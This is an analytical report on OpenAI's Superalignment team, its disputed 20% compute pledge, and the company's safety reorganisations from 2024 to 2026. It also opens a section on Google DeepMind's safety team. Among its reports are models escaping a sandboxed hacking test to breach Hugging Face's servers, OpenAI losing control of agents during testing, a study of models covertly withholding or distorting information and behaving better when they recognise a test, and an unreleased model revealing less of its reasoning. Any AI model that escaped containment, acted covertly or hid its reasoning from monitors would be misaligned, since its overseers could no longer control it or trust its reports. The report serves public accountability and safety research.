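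The weaker model in this experiment only supplied training labels for the stronger one. Journalists have described this as getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, which overstates it. This kind of experiment does not test what happens when the stronger model tries to deceive its supervisor.

After OpenAI disbanded the team, researchers elsewhere took up the question it had opened and worked out some of the theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, in one setting and under certain assumptions, the stronger model outperforms its teacher by at least the amount the two disagree. It also shows that a poor teacher limits the student, and that too much training on a weak teacher's labels leads the student to overfit to them. OpenAI's non-profit also gave the University of California, Berkeley, $950,000 for superalignment research in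 2024, according to tax data in Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

### The board crisis

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever voted for the dismissal, and the board chose him to deliver the news. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever lost his board seat. The directors who had removed Altman had mostly technical and academic backgrounds, and Fortune (2024) notes that their replacements had backgrounds in technology and business.

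When Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in 2026, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, testified that no single event had led to the decision. She described a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Natasha McCauley, another of those directors, said the board had come to doubt whether it could trust what Altman told it. Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, accused him of telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

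RTÉ reported that Sutskever testified he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman for the directors. If that year ended with Altman's firing, Sutskever had begun before he and Leike launched the Superalignment team. Sutskever, the team's most powerful supporter, was therefore probably gathering evidence against Altman while asking him for a fifth of the company's compute.

Nearly all of these witnesses had been parties to the dispute, and the jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Their reported testimony also concerns Altman's honesty, not how much compute the team received. It does show how badly relations among OpenAI's leaders had broken down. After the crisis, Sutskever stayed on OpenAI's staff but never returned to work, and Leike ran the team without him.

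### Two resignations and a reply

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving. In a friendly farewell, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike resigned the same week and criticized OpenAI in a set of posts. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the posts on 17 May. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models.

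OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them within the company.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on 18 May. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. They called for a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, and promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Major controversy erupts at OpenAI* (2024). They did not address his complaint about compute. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* interpreted the reply to mean that the best time to test for safety is while a company is building an actual product, and other journalists read it similarly.

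That view has some merit if AI progress is gradual, but the Superalignment team did not rely on speculation about distant systems. Sutskever and Leike said at the launch that they could study many of these problems empirically on existing models, and the weak-to-strong paper did so. A preference for experiments over theory is therefore no reason to close the team, though a preference for working on the next model rather than much later ones would be. Altman and Brockman came close to giving that second reason, but they also promised to keep working on the longer timescales.

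Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI gave a different explanation for the reorganisation itself, saying it had moved the researchers into its wider research division instead of keeping them separate. The argument is about research transfer, and a separate team can certainly fail at that. Holmes took the idea seriously but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. The timing makes the move look more like a reaction than a plan, since it came within days of the team losing both of its leaders. It also left no team responsible for requesting the 20%.

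### The refused requests

Four days after Leike's posts, Fortune published the fullest account of the team's compute, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which relied on about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI's management set each team's compute budget and reconsidered it every quarter, and that researchers with new projects could ask for "flex" compute between budget meetings. Flex compute was time on graphics processors (the chips that train and run AI models) beyond the team's budget.

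The Superalignment team's regular compute budget was far below 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and management routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. The team could still do some research, including the weak-to-strong work, but one source said the compute shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

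Kahn did not name his sources, and the people closest to a disappointed team are likely to take its side. But his sources had reason to want anonymity. Some feared for their jobs, and under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known of this clause and that OpenAI had never used it. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, so Kahn's account does not include the executives' reasons for the refusals.

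Two other reports support this account. According to OODA Loop, a person on the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI had often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, though this person may also have been one of Fortune's sources. In September 2024, former OpenAI employee William Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Saunders had quit OpenAI and was arguing for regulation, but making a false statement to the Senate carries some risk.

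Leike said publicly that the team "sometimes" struggled for compute, a milder account than that of Fortune's sources, who said OpenAI routinely refused its requests for more. Both accounts could be true, since a team can have enough compute one month and run short the next. None of these people said how much compute the team used. It seems to have received much less than 20% of OpenAI's mid-2023 stock, but the actual share is not public and could be 10% or 1%.

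### What 20% meant

The wording of the pledge confused people from the start. The South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured over the next four years. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described it as a fifth of the compute secured at the time. The Decoder's reading fits the words "secured to date" better, and it would mean that OpenAI pledged a fixed amount of compute that would not grow with the company.

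Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of processing a year, and that the company's total then triples every year. Tripling is an illustrative rate, and OpenAI's real one may differ. If the alignment researchers keep the use of 20 units a year, their share of the total after t years is

20% / 3ᵗ.

It falls to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three, although OpenAI has taken nothing away from them.

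This is also the generous reading, because it gives the researchers 20 units every year, or 80 over the whole period. The 20% could instead be a total spread over four years, or 5 units a year. One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never told the team which it meant, or whether it might give 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. The last row below uses 1% for those early years.

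| Years after the pledge | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute, units a year | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A falling share is a problem for work on the newest and largest models, which the plan required, because those models need more compute with each generation. It is not a problem for an experiment that stays the same size, since 20 units will run it in 2026 just as they did in 2023. On the generous reading, the team could have used a fifth as much compute in the first year as all of OpenAI had at the start. By the fourth year, a single serious experiment on the company's best model might have used up the team's allocation.

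When OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months into the pledge, 20 units a year would have been about 8% of the company's compute at this rate of growth, or 2% on the 5-unit reading. OpenAI could therefore have kept its word while giving the team only a small share of its compute at that point. Fortune's sources, however, compared the team's compute with the stock OpenAI already had in July 2023, and later growth cannot explain a shortfall against that.

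Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on how it is read. Under the reading that promises the most compute, OpenAI was breaking it from the first quarter if the compute was meant for the team. Under the reading in the last row of the table, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until mid-2026 and still kept its promise. The total would not be due until July 2027, so nobody could prove in May 2024 that OpenAI would miss it. A pledge that lets a company deny its alignment researchers compute for three years gives them very little protection.

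### Whose 20%?

In July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to research on AI safety. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was actually dedicating. The senators had changed the pledge in two ways, apparently without meaning to. They described it as a fifth of OpenAI's computing resources in general, which is more demanding than a fifth of what the company had secured when it made the pledge. They also described its purpose as AI safety, which is a much wider subject than superintelligence alignment.

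Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told US lawmakers in a letter on 31 July 2024 that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He maintained that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company and not one team. The next day Altman posted that at least 20% of "the computing resources" would go to "safety efforts across the entire company", and he presented this as what OpenAI had promised in July 2023 (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*).

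| | Share of what | For what | Over what time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | Not stated |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Compute OpenAI had secured | AI safety | Several years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

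Kwon had a point that OpenAI did not promise the whole 20% to the Superalignment team. In the announcement, OpenAI called the team its chief research bet and said it expected many other teams to contribute. The compute was for a problem, and another team working on that problem could properly have used some of it. Still, it was natural to assume that all of it was for the Superalignment team, because OpenAI announced the team and the compute in one sentence.

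Altman's version is harder to defend because he said that OpenAI had promised the compute to safety efforts in general. The announcement limits the 20% to superintelligence alignment and describes the safety of current models as separate, existing work. Altman and Kwon had therefore widened both the purpose of the pledge and the list of teams that could use it, and both presented the new version as the original pledge.

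The wider category makes the pledge much easier to satisfy because it includes product-safety work that OpenAI needs anyway to run its business, such as the monitoring of its coding agents that it described in 2026. In the example above, the pledge amounts to 20 units on the total-over-four-years reading. If OpenAI was already using 5 units a year on product safety in 2023, it would meet the commitment by continuing at that rate. If it did nothing until the fourth year and then devoted 1% of its compute to product safety, it would use 27 units in that year alone. In both cases, it could meet the pledge without using any compute to align superintelligence.

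Product safety deserves the compute, and Altman may well have believed that 20% for all safety work was a good use of it. He could have said that OpenAI had changed its mind, and explained why.

### Why the team lost its compute

Leike blamed OpenAI's focus on products, and other former staff agree with him. Saunders told the Senate that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment before rigour. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that during her years there the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). (The same report dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, which must be a mistake, because journalists had covered it in May of that year.) Campbell was a witness for Musk's side, and all three had left a company they were unhappy with. Their account is plausible but general, and none of them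 has publicly identified a request for processors that management refused in favour of a specific product.

No one has publicly reported that product-safety work took the team's compute, or that OpenAI kept borrowing its researchers for launches. The team still had about 25 people when it ended. As far as the public record shows, it competed for processors with parts of the company outside safety. Product safety began competing for compute later, when Altman and Kwon let it count toward the same 20%.

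A chip shortage is a weak excuse for OpenAI missing its compute target, because it had promised compute it had already secured, and reserving compute matters only when it is scarce. A shortage may still explain why management refused Superalignment's flex requests. Every AI company was short of chips in 2023, and if management was refusing most teams' requests, the refusals to Superalignment would be unremarkable. Kahn's sources do not say how other teams fared, which is probably the largest gap in his account.

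The leadership conflict made things worse. Five of Fortune's sources said that the team's access to compute deteriorated after November 2023, and that without Sutskever, no one on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for more. Leike's complaint about "the past few months" is consistent with this. One source disagreed, saying the trouble had been there from the beginning. The two accounts may be compatible, because a problem that worsened after November must have existed before then. If so, the conflict was not the original cause, and a settled board would not have been enough to get the team its 20%.

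Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, concludes that OpenAI had probably abandoned public safety for profit, since the alternative was that its safety experts were deluded. He finds it implausible that the company had merely closed a team it no longer needed, because Sutskever and Leike were skilled enough to move to prestigious work on making AI more capable and had no need to cling to an obsolete field. He adds that even if OpenAI's leaders had honestly come to think the risk smaller, ten months was far too soon to disband the team.

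Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is persuasive about the obsolete team, but the choice he ends with leaves out too much. Executives can believe in a risk and still refuse this quarter's request, expecting to make up for it later. Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic. This weakens Salib's case for treating the resignations as strong evidence, which assumes that safety researchers had no better place to work than OpenAI.

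The weakness of the pledge explains more than any of these motives, because any of them could have prevailed under it. OpenAI did not publish a schedule for the 20% or a method of calculating it, and it named nobody responsible for delivering it. The team requested compute through the same quarterly budget as everyone else. The executives who decided on its requests were also responsible for the company's other research and technology, and the team could appeal a refusal only to them. Outsiders could not check the figure, and they learned of a shortfall only when researchers resigned and talked to reporters.

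This explanation also rests partly on a single anonymous source, who described the missing metrics. But the announcement itself contains no schedule or formula, and OpenAI did not supply them when the senators asked. For the first few months, Sutskever seems to have protected the team's share informally because he had the standing to argue for it, but a written rule should have done this. OpenAI does not appear to have published any figure since then for how much of the 20% it has used, under any definition.

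## OpenAI's safety reorganisations, 2024 to 2026

After OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, it had no team that worked only on aligning systems smarter than people. Over the next two and a half years, it closed two more teams with "AGI" or "alignment" in their names, changed the leadership of a third team several times, and put its safety staff under a research executive. Alignment research continued throughout, but it is hard to tell whether it had a protected place in the company.

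OpenAI rarely announces who reports to whom, so most of the reporting lines below come from journalists.

| Team | Task | Leaders and reporting line | Fate by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage, senior adviser | Disbanded in October 2024, work absorbed by other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Communications support, by OpenAI's account | Josh Achiam | Closed in February 2026 |
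| Preparedness | Catastrophic-risk evaluation | Aleksander Madry to July 2024, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to early 2025; since summer 2026, several leads under Saachi Jain | Disbanded in July 2026 according to the Financial Times, which OpenAI denies |
| Safety Systems | Product safety, later including Preparedness | Lilian Weng, then Johannes Heidecke from 2024; since July 2026 Jain, under Mia Glaese | Merged with research in July 2026 |
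| Alignment | Technical alignment research | Glaese until July 2026, and apparently still under her in her wider role | Still at work |

### Departures and closures

In August 2024, Fortune published a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April. He found that roughly half of the employees who had focused on AGI safety had left. (Obsolete's *End of an Era* gives Fortune's number as more than half.) The count calls for some caution because Kokotajlo decided whom to include and, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as AGI approached. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own count.

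Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 a year later. If a group halves while the company more than doubles, its share of the staff falls to less than a quarter of what it was. New hires may have offset some of this decline, but even a team that kept its size would have become a smaller share of the company.

John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024, three months after Leike resigned. Weng, who led safety, left in November. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* includes both in its list of a year's departures.

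Brundage resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not expect OpenAI's leadership to dispute this. The parting seems to have been friendly, since OpenAI offered to support his later work. The closure removed a group whose job was to ask whether OpenAI's preparations as a whole were enough. It did not directly stop any alignment experiments, because Brundage worked on policy and governance.

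When OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, it described the team as a communications support function. On that description, the company lost no technical alignment research, and listing the team beside Superalignment as a second lost research team overstates the loss, though its name invites that reading. Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist and had reportedly left by August (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*).

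### Is there still a Preparedness team?

Preparedness has changed leaders more often than any other safety team at OpenAI. The company moved Madry, the team's first head, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work in that role (CNBC's report, carried by NBC Los Angeles as *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). Candela took over, then stepped down in early 2025 to become, in his words, an intern on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that recommends safeguards, had taken over all governance.

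By December 2025 OpenAI was advertising again for a head of preparedness, and it still had someone in that role in July 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and assigned its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it goes public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, objected that no single team now had an overview of the risks.

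OpenAI disputed this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin acknowledged that her outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Both describe separate people in charge of separate risks, and neither names anyone below Jain who is responsible for all of them. They differ over whether that still counts as a team. If OpenAI had a head of preparedness in July and the specialists reported directly to Jain in August, the reporting structure changed, which matters most for risks that cross subjects. For example, a model that is good at both hacking and improving itself may be more dangerous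 than either specialist's results suggest. Jain can combine those results, but she is also responsible for product safety.

Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on making AI more useful to people, and returned in October. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), he wrote that AI had since entered a different phase, in which safety had to become a central priority. His new role is to advise on the pace and implications of AI progress alongside Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki and Altman both said they had asked him to come back, which suggests that they were paying more attention to safety than in the spring. Infobae does not report that he will run Preparedness again.

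### The merger of safety and research

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The merger was not a response to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, which OpenAI later said took place from 11 to 13 July.

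The argument for merging is that safety work should enter development earlier, which was Mark Chen's stated aim. A safety team that first sees a model shortly before release can find faults, but by then the developers have made most of the choices that caused them. Merging should also help move research into practice, since alignment researchers who work beside the people training models are more likely to learn what would make a method usable. Glaese was head of alignment until the merger, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), so one could describe the change as promoting an alignment researcher to a position with more influence over training.

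Tom's Guide, however, points out that an independent safety team can act as a counterweight to people whose job is to make models more capable. In a merged organisation, the executive responsible for both a model's safety and its progress can have the final say on whether it is safe enough. She then faces Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of the employee with two tasks, because her progress on capability is easier to measure than her progress on alignment.

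A summer dispute over outside access shows what such an executive has to weigh. OpenAI had agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigate the July attack. The scope of METR's work sometimes caused friction, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. OpenAI said that Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would get too little access. METR's inquiry was limited. Both concerns were reasonable, but Glaese, the vice president for safety, was arguing for secrecy. If OpenAI had had a separate head of safety, a second executive might have made Korbak's argument at her level.

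Through Glaese, the alignment team now has the close tie to senior management that O'Reilly and Tushman recommend, but OpenAI has not said whether the team also has a budget that the rest of research cannot draw on. If it does, the merger could be good for long-term research. But if Glaese can move the team's people and processors to the next model whenever she needs them, its work depends on her priorities each quarter. She is a former head of alignment and may well protect the team, but her successor might not.

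### The alignment team today

OpenAI has a technical alignment team. Kolter included one when he described the company's safety groups in 2026, and OpenAI's research leaders refer to its Alignment blog. The team probably reports to Glaese, who probably reports to Mark Chen. OpenAI does not appear to have named a new head of alignment since her promotion. By comparison, one of the Superalignment team's two leaders sat on OpenAI's board.

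The work itself can be good. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, studied whether models would secretly pursue their own aims. They could not measure this directly, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task. They found these actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting.

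| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The researchers reported that rare but serious failures remained. They also warned that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks. OpenAI described harmful scheming as a future risk and said it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin it. The work is therefore long-term alignment research, and OpenAI published it sixteen months after the Superalignment team closed. It shows that OpenAI could produce such research without a dedicated team, but not how much more a dedicated team would have produced.

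Since then OpenAI has published tests of monitorability, or how well people can detect a model's misbehaviour from its written reasoning. California's attorney general also cites a recent OpenAI research report which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI has been open about this problem, which is central to alignment.

On 9 November 2026, by contrast, eight of the nine newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* page, a feed of company news, concerned current products or their misuse. They included a tool for stopping AI workloads, protections for teenagers, a cybersecurity model and documents for new releases. The other entry, on how OpenAI detects misalignment in its most advanced models, was close to alignment research. The page is weak evidence of how much research OpenAI does, because the Alignment blog is separate, but it shows what the company presents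 to the public as safety.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached "Critical", the highest danger level for cybersecurity in its framework.

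*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes OpenAI's response to the incident. The company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then reviewed these jobs one at a time. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays" in its research, which makes this a rare case of an AI lab slowing its main business for safety.

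The effects on alignment researchers were mixed. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, which gave alignment some priority over other research. But product-safety work had the same priority and could have taken the early places. Researchers also lost access to the newest models for some experiments while they waited.

OpenAI also now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and its plans refer to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Alignment researchers are the obvious people to gather that evidence for each large training run. The work is valuable and may teach them a lot, but it has to keep to the run's schedule, so it can displace their longer-term projects.

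The new monitoring system also takes up staff time. Detectors read a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless the teams can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI has not said how often these alerts occur. If they are frequent, the researchers on call will do less research, especially if the alerts come at night.

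### Monitoring compute and research compute

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers (running a model, as opposed to updating its weights). The 2023 pledge to superintelligence alignment was also 20%, but of a different quantity and for a different purpose.

Let M be the inference compute that OpenAI monitors and C the company's total compute. Monitoring then takes

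0.2 × M / C

of the total. If the monitored work came to a quarter of OpenAI's compute, an invented figure, monitoring would use 5%. OpenAI has published neither M nor C, and it says the cost varies substantially between workloads.

Compute used to run a monitor is also unavailable for alignment research, such as experiments on how people might supervise a system they don't understand. If engineers halved the cost of monitoring without making it less effective, the overhead would drop to 10% and safety would be no worse, whereas halving an alignment team's compute would usually mean fewer or smaller experiments.

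Monitoring can even make alignment research more expensive. It is compulsory for reinforcement learning and for evaluations that involve tools, on any model at least as capable as Sol, one of OpenAI's recent models. Many experiments on misbehaving agents fall into that category. Suppose an alignment team has a fixed amount of compute, B, and has to pay for the monitoring of its own experiments. It can then afford

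B / 1.2 ≈ 0.83 B

of research, a loss of about 17%. If OpenAI pays for the monitoring centrally, the team loses nothing directly. The company has promised not to pass the cost to customers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but it has not explained who inside the company bears it.

The monitoring is worth having because the July attack showed what can happen without enough of it, and the monitoring records could give researchers better evidence of how agents misbehave than any artificial test. OpenAI also says it continues to "invest aggressively in alignment research", but it gave a percentage only for the monitoring.

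### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, resigned at the start of October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, which Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes at length, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He blamed a culture of very confident people who expect to solve problems as they arise. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and the August pauses support that claim.

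Robinson worked on product safety, so his account is more direct evidence about the pace of releases than about the treatment of alignment research. But one of his two demands does concern alignment research. He wants new science to ensure that more capable models will make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wants it before anyone builds them. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports that he also thinks the problem lies deeper than particular rules or laws. If he is right, a written guarantee of staff and compute would help an alignment team less than its supporters hope, because managers who don't share the team's purpose will find ways around it.

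Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on preserving people's ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. In the summer of 2026, Balesni was promoting an agreement between companies not to build models that hide their reasoning, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack. In September, a news report claimed that Astra revealed less of its thinking than earlier models, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

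OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust" and said the decision was not about raising safety concerns. They declined to give details, saying they generally keep employment matters private.

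The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He and Balesni said that OpenAI's leaders also cited their use of disappearing messages. OpenAI confirmed that it had not approved the messaging app, but said this was not the only reason for the firings. Wang said the company told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier.

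Outsiders cannot settle this. OpenAI has a reputation to protect and a real need to guard its designs, and the researchers have careers to defend. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Thezvi sympathises with the researchers' case but accepts that OpenAI might have had good reasons that it could not easily share.

Whatever the motive, OpenAI lost three specialists in monitoring models' reasoning within months of discovering how badly it needed them. Korbak also says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. In a letter to the board and its safety committees, the three asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, honour its promise to bring in outside auditors, and set out how employees may work with them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Clear rules on outside contact would require little of OpenAI and would help alignment researchers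 in particular, since much of their field works outside the large companies.

### The lawsuit and the embedded assessors

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and he blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for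 a problem every major lab has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. If he wins, the order will most likely concern how OpenAI contains and monitors the models it is testing now. That could make the public safer, but it would put near-term safety work under a court deadline in addition to the release schedule, while long-term research would have neither.

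On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff will work as "embedded assessors". In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar offer.

| Assessor | Subject of its first assessment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
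| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, some for publication |

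ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will see source code, training data and unreleased models. Goodfire and METR may save the alignment team some work, or at least check what it does. But the access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

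In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Their published subjects also do not include the alignment team's staff or compute. An assessor might still hear about a shortage from a researcher, but under Apollo's terms, Apollo could not publish what it learned in such a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirmed the statement or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal.

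## Google DeepMind's AGI safety team beside Gemini safety

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has had an AGI safety team since 2016. No other large AI company appears to have kept long-term alignment research separate from product safety for as long. It has done so without a public compute pledge like OpenAI's and without giving the team a veto over releases. In July 2026 the team's leaders wrote that the team was putting more of its effort into Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. That could mean that years of research are reaching the models people use, or that product work is gradually taking over the team's time. Nearly all the evidence comes from the team's own leaders, often in posts meant to attract recruits, so the problems they admit deserve more weight than their praise.

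### One organisation, several teams

In February 2024 Google DeepMind brought its safety researchers together in an organisation named AI Safety and Alignment. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) described a new AGI safety team working alongside the existing Scalable Alignment team in London, and presented it as a rival to OpenAI's Superalignment team. Calling the team new was misleading, because it grew out of earlier alignment teams and Google DeepMind was mostly reorganising existing staff.

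Anca Dragan, a computer scientist who had worked at the self-driving car company Waymo, led the organisation and split her time between it and her laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. She told TechCrunch that she wanted models to understand people's preferences, know what they don't know, resist attacks and allow for differing values. All four goals could matter both to someone preparing next month's release and to someone worried about superintelligence.

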